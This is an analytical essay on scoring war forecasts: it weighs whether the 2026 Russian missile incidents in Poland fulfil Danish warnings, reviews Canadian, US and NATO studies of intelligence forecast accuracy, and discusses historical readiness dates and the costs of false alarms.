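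Tusk read this case differently, saying in AsiaOne's *Russian missiles land in Poland, as Europe held military drills nearby* (2026) that "we are dealing with an intentional provocation". One missile fell about 35 kilometres from European troops who were in the region for a two-week exercise, practising for a possible postwar mission in Ukraine. NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, called the incident a "grave violation" of Polish airspace but also "a consequence of Russia's ongoing war against Ukraine", which sounds more like spillover. On the same day the head of British defence intelligence, Lieutenant General Matthew Jones, said he was confident that Russia did not actively seek war with NATO, but he named a miscalculation as his greatest fear.

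Russia denied that the missiles were its own. Its ambassador, Georgy Mikhno, spoke of "unsubstantiated assumptions" after Poland summoned him on 24 November, according to Notes From Poland's *Russia denies its missiles hit Poland* (2026). The denial is not credible if the prosecutors identified the debris correctly, but knowing who built the missiles does not explain why they came down where they did.

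The evidence on intent is thin. *Russian missiles that fell in Poland were only weeks old* (Vivdych, 2026) reports an estimate by Poland's operational commander that Russia used 72 Kh-101s that night. The three that entered Poland were about 4 percent of them. If each missile independently had a one in a hundred chance of straying into Poland, three or more would do so on only about one such night in 28, which would make an accident look doubtful. However, jamming or a route-planning mistake could send several astray together, and nobody has published a true rate of straying for this missile. The nearby exercise hints at intent, but the July missile flew much deeper into Poland than some of the November ones without such an exercise to explain it, and Tusk did not think Poland was its target. Putin had also just promised to retaliate for Ukrainian strikes on the bridge to Crimea, which gave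 Russia another reason for a heavy attack that night.

### Does an armed missile in a field count?

Anyone scoring the warnings of August and September would have to decide whether any of this was the limited attack that officials had in mind, and the answer depends on the scoring rule. The table includes a third case, an explosive drone that staff found at a German airport in August, which is apparently the foiled attack on Leipzig/Halle that the Danes mention.

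| Rule for counting an attack | Missile of 30 July | Missiles of 20 November | Airport drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| An armed Russian weapon explodes on NATO territory | Yes | Probably | No |
| Russia meant to hit a target there | Tusk saw no reason to think so | Tusk thought it an intentional provocation; Russia denies involvement | Yes, according to German authorities |
| NATO treats the event as an armed attack under Article 5 | No | Not by early December | No |

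The November entry in the first row is qualified with "probably" because prosecutors were still trying to establish what kind of warhead the missiles had carried, according to Nasz Dziennik's *Sprawa trzech rosyjskich rakiet w prokuraturze w Lublinie* (2026), though cameras recorded a loud explosion and a flash at one of the sites.

A forecaster who had given a 10 percent chance of a limited Russian attack on a NATO country by the end of 2026 would get a Brier score of 0.81 under the first rule, which counts the event as having happened. Under the third rule, the score would be 0.01 if no further attack comes by the end of the year. The score therefore depends far more on the choice of rule than on the forecaster's knowledge of Russia.

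The first rule is the easiest to apply, but it makes the warnings trivial. CP24 reported that a drone carrying explosives hit an apartment building in Romania in May 2026 and injured two people. NATO jets had shot down Russian drones over Poland in September 2025. If every weapon that lands on allied soil counts, such attacks already happen several times a year, and calling the risk "low" was badly wrong. The rule would also miss the scenario in which Russia attacks with Ukrainian-made drones.

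By the Danes' own usage, the July missile was not an attack. They wrote in September that Russian drones and "in some cases, even missiles" had hit NATO countries, cited this as a sign that Russia was taking more risks, and described a limited attack as something that might happen later. They also limited the warning to NATO countries that border Russia. Poland does, at Kaliningrad, but Romania and Germany do not, so neither the apartment building nor the airport could have counted, whatever Moscow intended.

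On this reading, the November missiles probably do not count either. The Danes imagined strikes on infrastructure vital to Ukraine's supplies, after which Russia might claim that Ukrainian jamming had sent the weapons off course. The missiles damaged no infrastructure, and Russia denied they were its own instead of blaming jamming. But a deliberate strike that missed would leave the same physical evidence. In the Danish scenario, Russia would also have an excuse ready, so the evidence about intent will probably be poor even if the forecast comes true.

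A scorer who let NATO decide whether an attack had occurred would have an official ruling, but could miss a real attack. Article 5 is not automatic, and all 32 members have to agree to use it. In the American scenario, Putin attacks to show that they will not agree. If he succeeded, NATO would not call the event an attack, and the scorer would record that nothing had happened.

The allies' reactions in the following days illustrated this problem. ABC News' *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (2026) reports that NATO was still struggling to decide how to respond on 1 December. The next day Poland asked its allies to consider shooting down missiles and drones that threatened their territory, while the United States warned against letting the war spread (PBS News, *Rubio warns against widening the Ukraine war as Poland seeks missile shootdowns*, 2026). The foreign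 ministers did not agree on whether Poland could shoot down missiles over Ukraine, as Stan (2026) reports in *„Fără consens”. Rutte recunoaște eșecul țărilor NATO în privința solicitării majore*. Poland had a reason to call the missiles a provocation because it wanted permission to act, and the United States had a reason to play them down because it was mediating between Moscow and Kyiv. Even if both were sincere, neither is a neutral judge of whether a forecast came true.

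A usable question would have to name the weapons, the countries and the deadline in advance, and a panel with access to the debris and flight data would have to judge intent. Even then, some cases would stay undecided for years. The 2022 question that required 50,000 Russian troops in Ukraine avoided this problem because a deployment that large would have to be deliberate. A similar threshold would not work for forecasts of a limited attack, since Russia would choose a small, ambiguous action to make it unclear whether it had attacked.

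### What a ceasefire would do to the dates

In November 2026, American envoys were trying to speed up talks on ending the war in Ukraine. AsiaOne reported that Jared Kushner had told European leaders that Washington believed Russia was "comfortable" with NATO-like security guarantees for Ukraine. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that even quasi-membership in NATO would be unacceptable, and the two sides remained far apart. The Danes had written in September that Putin was highly unlikely to compromise on his basic aims.

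A settlement would affect the two Danish warnings in opposite ways. It would remove much of the reason for a desperate attack, since Putin would no longer need to cut off Ukraine's supplies and would have the way out that American officials thought he might lack. But it would also meet the first condition of the 2025 timeline, and Russia could begin to rebuild its forces for a larger war. Headlines might then report that the danger had been put off by two or five years, although the timeline's two- and five-year periods would only just have started.

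European troops might be in Ukraine by then, and Putin has said that Russia would treat them as legitimate targets. If Russian missiles killed soldiers from a NATO country at a base near Lviv, Russia would have attacked an ally's forces but not allied territory. It is unclear from the wording of the Danish and German warnings whether that would count as the war described in them.

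## What studies found when they scored intelligence forecasts in bulk

Measuring how accurate an intelligence service usually is takes hundreds of forecasts with stated probabilities and known outcomes, so a handful of war warnings is not enough. Abbot Smith had found such measurement close to impossible at the CIA. A Canadian government unit later built up the necessary record because its manager had analysts give numerical probabilities for most of their forecasts.

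### Fifteen analysts in Ottawa

Alan Barnes ran the Middle East and Africa division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes strategic assessments for senior Canadian officials. He gave his analysts a fixed list of probability terms, each tied to a number on a nine-point scale: 0, 10, 25, 40, 50, 60, 75, 90 and 100 percent. David Mandel, the defence scientist who studied the division's record with Barnes, explained in Policy Options that "very unlikely" meant 10 percent and "almost certain" meant 90 percent. The numbers appeared only in internal versions of the reports, so officials outside the division saw just the words.

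*A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel, Barnes and Richards, 2013), the programme's first report, covered 1,422 forecasts. The best-known results come from *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which examined the division's reports from March 2005 to December 2011 and found 3,881 judgments. About a quarter of these explained past or current events, and 15 percent were conditional forecasts of the form "if X happens, then Y is likely". The study excluded both groups, so it would not have scored a conditional forecast like the Danish timeline for Russia.

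| Stage of selection | Forecasts left |
|---|---|
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 |
| Analyst had given a number | 1,943 |
| Outcome was clear | 1,562 |
| After removing team forecasts and incomplete records | 1,514 |

Forecasts without a number mostly used words such as "could" or "might", as many of the warnings about Taiwan did. One numerical forecast gave a 10 percent chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

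Two experts from outside the division judged the outcomes. Each took a separate share of the forecasts, and both judged the same 50 as a check, agreeing on 90 percent. Random mistakes in judging outcomes would usually make accurate forecasts look worse, so they are unlikely to explain the good results. Some caution is warranted because Barnes was helping to assess his own division. He did not judge the outcomes, but he did review the ratings of how hard and how important each forecast was.

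### Accurate but too cautious

The analysts did very well. In 94 percent of cases their forecast was on the right side of 50 percent, and their average Brier score was 0.074. Statisticians can split that score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The uncertainty term is the score of someone who forecasts the base rate for every event. A value of 0.240 means about 40 or 60 percent of the forecast events happened. The analysts' discrimination reduced that score by 0.182, or 76 percent. In an earlier study of political experts by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the figure for the best forecasters was about 20 percent.

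More experienced analysts did better. In randomly chosen pairs of one event that happened and one that didn't, senior analysts had given the higher probability to the event that happened about 95 percent of the time, and junior analysts about 91 percent.

Most of the remaining miscalibration came from underconfidence, meaning the analysts gave probabilities too close to 50 percent. Changing their 75 percent forecasts to 90 percent and their 25 percent forecasts to 10 percent reduced the typical gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Mandel and Barnes chose this correction using the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably work less well on new ones. They advised other agencies to study their own records before adopting it.

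The analysts were most underconfident on the harder forecasts and on those that mattered most to policy, although people are normally overconfident about hard questions. Mandel and Barnes think the reason is that analysts have to defend their work to managers and sceptical readers, and take more care when a mistake would have serious consequences. If the agencies that warn about Russia and China are also underconfident, they will understate the chance of a likely war and overstate the chance of an unlikely one.

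The scores might have depended on leaving out the vague forecasts, so Mandel and Barnes added them back. The Brier score worsened to 0.090 when they gave partial credit for unclear outcomes and to 0.097 when they treated every "could" and "might" as 50 percent, but both scores are still good.

But these scores are based on the probabilities the analysts had in mind, and the officials who received the reports never saw those numbers. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), a later review of the Canadian programme, found that accuracy fell substantially if readers relied on their own interpretation of the words. President Kennedy had the same difficulty interpreting "a fair chance" in 1961.

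### Were the forecasts too easy?

In *Judging political judgment* (2014), a commentary in the journal that published the Canadian study, Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers pointed out that 59 percent of the study's forecasts covered less than six months and 96 percent less than a year. Mandel and Barnes had found no loss of discrimination beyond six months, but with only about 60 forecasts covering a year or more, their data could show almost nothing about discrimination beyond a year.

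Tetlock and Mellers also suspected that many of the questions were easy. More than half of the forecasts earned a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, which requires giving 0 or 10 percent to something that doesn't happen, or 90 or 100 percent to something that does. A weather forecaster gets a better score in Phoenix than in St Louis because the weather in Phoenix changes less. The Canadian experts had rated 55 percent of the forecasts as "harder", but only after the events, when it is hard to remember how uncertain things looked.

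Although 40 or 60 percent of the forecast events happened, the analysts could still have earned their score by saying "no" to a long list of unlikely disasters. Mandel and Barnes counted a statement such as "President X will not be elected" as an event that happened if X lost. An analyst could therefore have forecast no change in every report and still produced a base rate near one half.

Mandel and Barnes (2017) tested the objection in a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*. They drew 3,622 forecasts from strategic intelligence reports and translated verbal probabilities such as "likely" into numbers for the 2,013 that were worded precisely enough. Those forecasts again showed very good calibration and discrimination, with underconfidence.

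Easy topics do not seem to explain the analysts' accuracy. If they did, the analysts should have done best where they were almost certain, at 5 percent or less or 95 percent or more, but these forecasts discriminated less well than the others and were about equally well calibrated. The "key judgments", which a report presents as its most authoritative, were as accurate as the rest. When Mandel and Barnes assigned 50 percent to all 1,609 forecasts that were too vague to score, the whole set still did far better than guessing.

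These tests weaken the objection but do not remove it. They compare the reports' forecasts only with each other, so they cannot show whether the whole set was easier than the questions in other studies. An analyst's certainty is also an imperfect sign that a question is easy, because some people are certain about hard questions. The 1,609 vague forecasts, 44 percent of the total, remain a serious failing in the reports whatever score they receive.

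In their commentary, Tetlock and Mellers also raised a problem that matters more for war. A question about whether Chinese and Japanese forces will have a fatal clash in the East China Sea by a certain date will look easy afterwards if they do not, even though one nervous junior officer could have changed the answer. Brier scores also weight every question equally. Tetlock and Mellers remarked that analysts who were wrong only once, but missed World War III, should not expect public praise. If the Canadian unit had made one more forecast, giving a 10 percent chance to a world war that then broke out, its average score would have risen only from 0.074 to about 0.0745.

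### A prediction market inside the US agencies

American evidence is less favorable. The US intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market in which staff used points to bet on future events, and the price of a bet on an event served as the group's estimate of its probability. The market had thousands of participants, several hundred of them regular. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the market's forecasts with those in 41 analysts' reports from 2012 to 2014. Several agencies produced these reports jointly, and officials regarded them as high-quality work.

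The reports gave no percentages, so Stastny and Lehner turned the reports' statements into 99 questions and posted them on the market. For example, a statement that a country was at risk of widespread violence might become a question about whether fighting between two groups would kill at least 100 people in a single week before a certain date. Five experienced analysts then inferred probabilities from the reports, as readers had done in Lehner's earlier study. Two or three of the analysts did this for most questions.

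On average, the market's probability was 30 percentage points away from the outcome, and the probability implied by the reports was 42 points away. Newer information does not seem to explain the difference, because the market's advantage was largest when a question opened within about five weeks of the report and almost disappeared when the delay was more than 50 days.

Both the reports and the market overestimated the probability of most events. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Stastny and Lehner published.

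| Probability given | Events that happened: reports | Events that happened: market |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 4 of 19 | 1 of 33 |
| 20–40% | 1 of 29 | 4 of 35 |
| 40–60% | 2 of 22 | 3 of 10 |
| 60–80% | 8 of 24 | 4 of 15 |
| 80–100% | 3 of 5 | 6 of 6 |

About 18 of the 99 events happened. Someone who gave every event a 0% chance would have been off by about 18 percentage points on average, less than both the reports and the market, but would have missed every event that happened. A good average is therefore poor evidence that a forecaster can give useful warning.

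Mandel disputed the comparison. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is*..., noted that the five readers had given their own forecasts before they read each report, and argued that these probably influenced what they thought the report implied. The readers' own forecasts and their readings of the reports had a correlation of 0.52. He also calculated Brier scores for each kind of forecast:

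| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own view before reading the report | 0.194 |
| What readers thought the report implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own view after reading the report | 0.150 |

Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, replied that the correlation between readers' personal views and their interpretations of the reports proves little. Someone who forecasts Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies out a website's forecast will produce two similar lists, because both will have warm summers. Lehner and Stastny therefore compared each reader's interpretations with other readers' personal views, which could not have influenced them. The average correlation was 0.26 in that comparison and 0.43 when the views and interpretations came from the same reader. From this they estimated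 that personal views explained about 12 percent of the variation in what readers thought the reports implied.

They were right about the correlation but did not explain the first two scores in Mandel's table. A few analysts working alone, before they had read the reports, did about as well as a market with several hundred regular participants. This makes it doubtful that the market's advantage came from pooling many opinions. The market's participants could also choose their questions and quickly learned whether they had been right, which report writers usually cannot do.

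The reports' poor result matters even if readers partly misunderstood them, because a minister would have had the same trouble. On 22 of the 83 questions that had at least two readers, their estimates of what the report implied differed by 50 points or more. But some readers apparently learned something from the analysis while rejecting its conclusion. In 37 cases a reader moved away from the forecast that a report seemed to make, and in 32 of these the new view was more accurate.

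### The Good Judgment tournament

The largest body of scored forecasts comes from a tournament run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The Good Judgment Project, a university team that included Tetlock and Mellers, won the tournament with volunteer forecasters. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 of these volunteers made on 344 questions over three years.

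On average the volunteers were 65.4 percent sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3 percent of the time. Their calibration was excellent overall but worse at the extremes. Forecasters who claimed to be certain, as Oriana Skylar Mastro did about China using force against Taiwan, were right 84 percent of the time, while those who were 95 percent sure were right 90 percent of the time. Very confident forecasts did worst when people made them soon after a question opened.

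Moore and colleagues randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, and to receive an hour of probability training or none. Untrained people working alone were overconfident by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points for trained people in teams. Years of practice did not improve calibration further. People who rated themselves as experts on a question were not reliably more accurate.

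The volunteers had several advantages. They could skip questions, revise their forecasts as often as they liked and see their scores, and many spent hours each week on research. The average question was open for 114 days and the longest for 549. IARPA tried to leave out events with a chance below 10 percent or above 90 percent because it considered such questions too easy. Most estimates of the chance of a great-power war in the coming year would fall below 10 percent, so the tournament was designed to exclude the forecasts that defence planners most need.

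### Why officials in a classroom did worse

Jeffrey Friedman, who had led the earlier study of what forecasts lose when people round them into words, found a very different result among national security officials. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), he surveyed 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners between 2015 and 2023. They were attending the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, the Canadian Forces College or the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School, and nearly three quarters were serving military officers. Each official estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for a total of 63,130 judgments.

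When the officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance, it was true 57 percent of the time, and when they gave 10 percent, it was true 32 percent of the time. When they claimed complete certainty either way, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 percent of them would have done better by answering 50 percent to everything. They could tell fairly well which statements were more likely to be true, but they were far too sure of their answers. Being less certain throughout would have improved the scores of 96 percent of them.

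Officials were also overconfident when they used words instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time. But reading for two minutes about the overconfidence of earlier groups improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274 (lower is better).

Friedman also found that officials were too ready to believe whatever statement they were asked to judge. He asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others the reverse. The two average answers should add up to about 100 percent, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110. An official may therefore give a higher probability of China invading Taiwan when asked how likely an invasion is than when asked how likely peace is. The excess averages five points per answer, which hardly matters for an event with an even chance but would double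 the estimate for one with a 5 percent chance.

The Canadian and NATO results suggest opposite adjustments to a 10 percent forecast of war. Mandel and Barnes's correction, based on the Canadian forecasts, would lower it to zero, but when the NATO officials in Friedman's study gave a statement a 10 percent chance of being true, it was true almost a third of the time. Neither figure should be applied to forecasts of great-power war.

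Most of Friedman's questions asked about facts, such as whether NATO members spent more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and only 2,546 of the judgments concerned the future. This does not explain the gap with Canada, because the officials were even more overconfident in their forecasts than in their judgments about facts. Nationality doesn't explain it either, since Canada's military college took part and all nineteen groups were overconfident.

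The studies also differed in who chose the questions and how people worked on them.

| Forecasts | Who chose the questions | How people worked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian reports | The analysts, with their managers | Research, consultation and review | Underconfident |
| US reports, as readers understood them | Researchers, using the reports | Joint work by several agencies | Most probabilities too high |
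| Good Judgment | IARPA, but volunteers could skip any | Weeks or months, with scores | Slightly overconfident |
| Friedman's survey | The researcher | One short survey, alone | Very overconfident |

Friedman suggests that most officials are instinctively overconfident, and that an intelligence agency's procedures may correct this or even overcorrect it. The Canadian analysts' extra caution on important questions fits his explanation. The American reports fit it less well, because they also went through consultation and review.

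The choice of questions probably explains some of the difference. Analysts writing reports can skip a question they cannot judge, such as whether a government will fall, but officials taking a survey have to answer. The American reports did badly when researchers turned their broad statements into narrow questions that the reports' writers had not chosen. The best test would be to give the same analysts both tasks, which nobody has yet done. The warnings about Taiwan and NATO are in some ways more like the survey, because politicians and journalists keep asking about the same war whether or not the evidence supports an answer.

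### How few of the forecasts concern great-power war

Hardly any of these forecasts give much information about war between great powers several years ahead. The Canadian analysts forecast events in the Middle East and Africa, usually less than a year ahead. Most questions on the US prediction market were open for several months to a year. Friedman's examples include forecasts about a ceasefire in Ukraine by the end of 2022 and the recapture of two Iraqi cities within six months.

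Of the forecasts scored in this research, those of when a country will get nuclear weapons are the most similar to forecasts of when an army will be ready to invade. Friedman reports that Nicholas Miller scored 199 of these nuclear judgments from US National Intelligence Estimates. The judgments were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. The improvement is encouraging for estimates of what a state will be able to do, though a first nuclear test is much easier to recognise than an army's readiness to invade an island.

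Tetlock and colleagues studied forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, mainly on which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which borders would change. They chose these subjects because nuclear status and borders change slowly, which gave forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not new borders. Tetlock and colleagues warned against drawing firm conclusions, because the samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think.

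They also described an error that grows with the forecast horizon. Some people average yearly risks instead of compounding them, so they treat a 1 percent chance each year as a 1 percent chance over 25 years, when it is about 22 percent. Forecasters who are well calibrated over six months could therefore be badly wrong over a decade, even if they judge the first year correctly.

In 1997, Tetlock and colleagues also asked specialists and generalists about nuclear war, over periods of up to 100 years. No nuclear war broke out in the first 25 years. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if one had, the specialists' advantage over the generalists disappeared. The last of the forecasts can't be scored until 2097.

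## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The bulk studies cover little great-power war, so the individual cases are still the best evidence on long-range forecasts of it. In the table, the horizon is the time from when a forecast was made to the date it gave.

| Case | Kind of claim | Horizon | Evidence | Outcome by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German General Staff on Russia, 1914 | Readiness date, 1916–17 | 2–3 years | Russian army programme and railways | Germany went to war first, so nobody can score it |
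| British ten-year rule, 1919–32 | Assumption of no great war | 10 years | Mainly a wish to limit spending | Right at first, wrong from September 1929 |
| British rearmament, 1934 | Readiness date for Britain's own forces, about 1939 | 5 years | View of Germany as the main long-term enemy | War in 1939, with the forces incomplete |
| Hitler to his commanders, 1937 | Latest event date, 1943–45 | 6–8 years | His own intentions | He went to war in 1939 |
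| NSC-68, 1950 | Conditional readiness date, 1954 | 4 years | Projected count of atomic bombs | No war; the count was somewhat too high |
| NIE-3, 1950 | Period of danger through 1954 | Up to 4 years | Projected strength relative to the West | No general war |
| American worst-case papers, to 1952 | Readiness date, receding | 1.5–2 years | The most that Soviet forces could plausibly do | No attack, but the papers had not forecast one |
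| British committee, 1951 | No Soviet total war before 1955 | 3 years | Judgment of Soviet aims | Right |
| American missile forecast, 1957 | Up to 500 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961 | 3.5 years | Estimated factory capacity | Four |
| Window of vulnerability, 1978 | Readiness date, 1980–81 | 2–3 years | Soviet missile tests | Soviet forces were barely able by 1991 |
| American warning on Ukraine, 2021 | Event date, "as soon as early 2022" | 12 weeks | Troops in place and a Russian plan | Invasion on 24 February 2022 |
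| Burns on Taiwan, 2023 | Order to be ready by 2027 | 4 years | Secret intelligence | Open |
| Minihan on China, 2023 | Event date, 2025 | 2 years | "My gut" | No war |
| German officials on Russia, 2024 | Readiness date, 2029 | 5 years | Russian troops and arms production | Open |
| Danish timeline for Russia, 2025 | Conditional readiness dates | 6 months to 5 years after the fighting stops | Russian rearmament | The periods have not begun |
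| Danish warning on Russia, 2026 | Event forecast of a limited attack | Months to a few years | Pressure on Russia and its growing risk-taking | Open, unless the missiles in Poland count |

Many of these forecasts are famous because of what happened next, so they are not a fair sample. Chan's 1979 article *The Intelligence of Stupidity* warned of important biases in case studies that look back at failed warnings. Still, outsiders correctly forecast an attack only once, over Ukraine, and only twelve weeks ahead. The other clear successes were forecasts of peace.

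### From being able to attack to attacking

Readers have repeatedly taken readiness dates as predictions of war, partly because they want predictions, intelligence agencies rarely supply them, and a readiness date is the nearest substitute. War on the Rocks points out that policymakers, journalists and the public expect the agencies to name the date and time of an attack, although the US agencies explicitly say they do not predict.

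Mistaking a forecast of readiness for a forecast of war can produce a large error. Suppose a rival has a 70 percent chance of being ready by a certain year and, if it is ready, a 10 percent chance of attacking by then. If it would never attack before it was ready, the chance of war is 7 percent, and treating the 70 percent as the chance of war overstates the danger tenfold. These figures are invented, but for Taiwan and for NATO in 2029, officials have published far more about readiness than about the chance that a ready rival would attack.

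After a date passes, people can make the opposite mistake of recasting what sounded like a forecast of war as a forecast of readiness, as may happen with Davidson's warning. The only way to prevent this is to record what the forecaster claimed at the time.

In *Strategic Warning*, Cynthia Grabo, an American warning analyst writing in the early 1970s, ranked these judgments by reliability. In her view, analysts have a good and sometimes excellent chance of telling whether an enemy is preparing to attack. They are less reliable on whether its preparations are complete, even less reliable on when they will be complete, and least reliable on when it will strike. Her ranking therefore puts a readiness date several years ahead near the bottom and an event date last.

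### Preparations that people can see

Grabo's cases mostly involve armies that were already gathering. From December 1944 Japanese officers watched Soviet forces build up in the Far East, and by July 1945 they had correctly concluded that the Soviets would attack Manchuria and would be ready at any time after 1 August. The attack came on the night of 8 August. The officers' estimate of when the Soviets would be ready was excellent, but the Japanese army in Manchuria still had no immediate warning of the attack.

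This happens because an army makes its most visible preparations first. Moving divisions and supplies can take months and is almost impossible to hide completely. Once the troops are in place, a commander needs only a few hours to order the attack, and the last steps are easy to conceal. Grabo therefore rejected the common idea that evidence gets clearer as an attack approaches.

The attacker may also change the date. Grabo cites a study of 162 operations with a planned starting day, of which about 44 percent started late, 5 percent started early and 51 percent were on time. Bad weather and administrative problems caused most delays. Hitler is said to have postponed his 1940 attack in the west 29 times. Hans Oster, a German officer, told the Dutch about nearly every date, and they ignored his last warning, which was correct.

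When troops are in position, a missed date is weak evidence that the attack has been called off. In 1968 the Soviets had largely finished deploying against Czechoslovakia by 1 August, when American analysts were most ready to believe in an invasion. Moscow then reached a political agreement with Prague, and the analysts began to emphasize the danger less, even though the forces were still growing. The Soviets invaded on the night of 20 August.

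A forecast based on projected capability is different because the forces do not exist yet. Analysts have to guess what a rival will build, how well it will work and what the rival's leaders will then want. American analysts misjudged what the Soviets would build during the missile gap, and how well the Russian army would fight in 2022. Analysts may also wait decades to learn whether such a forecast was right, because a rival can keep improving its forces without using them. The limited attack on NATO that the Danes described fits neither pattern, since it might not need a visible build-up or new forces.

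### Why some dates keep moving

A forecast date that keeps moving back discredits the forecaster only in some cases. Britain's ten-year rule and the American worst-case papers used a fixed interval as a planning convention. The Danish dates move because the war in Ukraine continues. In other cases, such as Robert O'Brien's two-year warnings about Taiwan, the first date passed and the forecaster gave another.

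As with the Taiwan dates, it helps to check whether the gap is shrinking and why the forecaster moved the date. Officials who have pushed back their estimate of when China will be ready cite the purge of its generals, which others can check. A forecaster who moves a date without explaining what was wrong with the old one gives readers no reason to trust the new one.

### Who wants a date

Armed forces need ships, missile stocks and trained officers that take years to produce. A minister who hears only that war is possible cannot tell whether a ship due in 2032 will arrive in time. Waiting for clear evidence is also unsafe, because by the time a warning is unambiguous, it is much too late to order a ship. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, argues that dividing warnings into ambiguous and unambiguous ones gives policymakers a false sense of security, and uses Pearl Harbor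 and the 1973 Arab-Israeli war as examples.

Planners can therefore need a date to prepare for, as the British did in the 1930s, even when nobody can forecast well when war will start. This causes problems when other people treat the planning deadline as information about the enemy.

Commanders and finance ministries also have an interest in which date is forecast. Richard Betts, an American political scientist who studied surprise attacks, thought defence planning was especially open to this problem. According to a summary in E-International Relations, he argued that evidence about an enemy's future strength and aims is so uncertain that officials can use it to justify policies they already favour. Financial interests can also favour a later date, as when the British Treasury benefited from assuming ten years of peace.

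Fear of blame probably leads forecasters to choose early dates. A general may have to explain a defeat after wrongly predicting peace, whereas if a predicted war doesn't happen, the general can say that preparation deterred it.

### When a false alarm is worth its cost

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Colleagues kept bringing him predictions of war. "I denied it each time," he reputedly said. "I was only wrong twice." If he made one forecast a year and gave war no chance each time, his Brier score was about 0.04, better than the Canadian analysts' 0.074, even though he missed both world wars.

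People usually defend warnings that do not come true by arguing that missing a war does far more harm than a false alarm. Suppose preparing uses 1 unit of resources and would prevent a loss of 50 units if war came. Preparing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of war is above 2 percent. At 3 percent, 97 of every 100 alarms would be false, but a government that prepared every time would still have made the right choice.

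This is a good argument for preparing, but it does not make war more likely. If an analyst raises a 3 percent estimate to 30 percent because the stakes are high, and a minister then allows for the stakes again, they have counted them twice. The analyst should report 3 percent and let the minister decide how much to prepare.

A false alarm can also make people less likely to believe the next warning. Israel's commanders thought an Arab attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when it came. Betts cites an account that General Elazar, the chief of staff, lost credibility by being wrong in May and so could not persuade his colleagues when he was right in October. In Laos in 1969, American analysts correctly forecast a North Vietnamese offensive for eight weeks in a row, then dropped the forecast, partly because readers had begun to doubt it. The offensive came in February, four months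 after the first warning.

Some false alarms are deliberate. Grabo writes that for at least a year before the Korean War, American intelligence received about one report a month saying that the North would attack on a particular date. She suspected that the North Koreans or the Soviets had planted many of them. The June 1950 report was right, but when reports give a new date every month, one of them will match the attack whether or not its source knew anything.

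### A prevented war or one that was never coming

In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) quotes the observation that "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms", because they give leaders time to avert the threat. Grabo reports that commanders have postponed attacks, or brought them forward, just because they thought the enemy knew the date. So warnings can change what happens, although delaying an attack is much easier than making a government give up a war.

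Peace is almost useless as evidence that a warning worked. Suppose that under one theory, a rival had a 50 percent chance of attacking if nobody responded, but only a 10 percent chance if the threatened country armed. Under a second theory, the chance was 2 percent either way. The country arms and no attack comes. The probability of that outcome was 90 percent under the first theory and 98 percent under the second, so someone who initially thought the theories equally likely should now give 48 percent to the first and 52 percent to the second.

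Better evidence has to come from the rival. A record showing that it ordered an attack and then cancelled it because of the other side's preparations would be close to proof. Troops that assemble and then withdraw after a warning are weaker evidence, since they may have been there to bluff. The lack of any known Soviet decision for general war in the early 1950s counts against the claim that rearmament stopped one. But rearmament may still have prevented a war by keeping Stalin from ever planning it.

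If warnings are usually right and the response prevents the war, war should follow more often when governments ignore the warning. German politicians refused preventive war in 1875 and 1887, and decades of peace followed. War did come in the cases described in Betts (1982), *Surprise Attack*. Stalin had abundant warning of the German invasion in 1941 but thought he could avert it by avoiding defensive measures that might provoke Hitler. Historians rarely write books about ignored warnings that were not followed by war, so nobody knows how common those are.

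Ikani would judge a warning by the quality of the analysis, how well it reached leaders and whether they took it seriously. By this standard, the American warning about Ukraine was a full success even though Russia invaded. This is fairer than judging warnings by whether war followed, and it allows for a problem described in The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*: often no single office is responsible for turning a warning into action. But the standard still requires deciding whether the analysis was accurate, which nobody can do for a war that never came.

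A forecaster could make scoring easier by giving two probabilities, one for war if the government acts and one for war if it does not. Over many forecasts, a scorer could check each set of probabilities against the cases where its condition came true. Davidson and the other officials who warned about Taiwan gave neither probability.

### How often great powers fight

Without good evidence about a particular war, a forecaster can start from the base rate. For great-power war this depends heavily on what counts.

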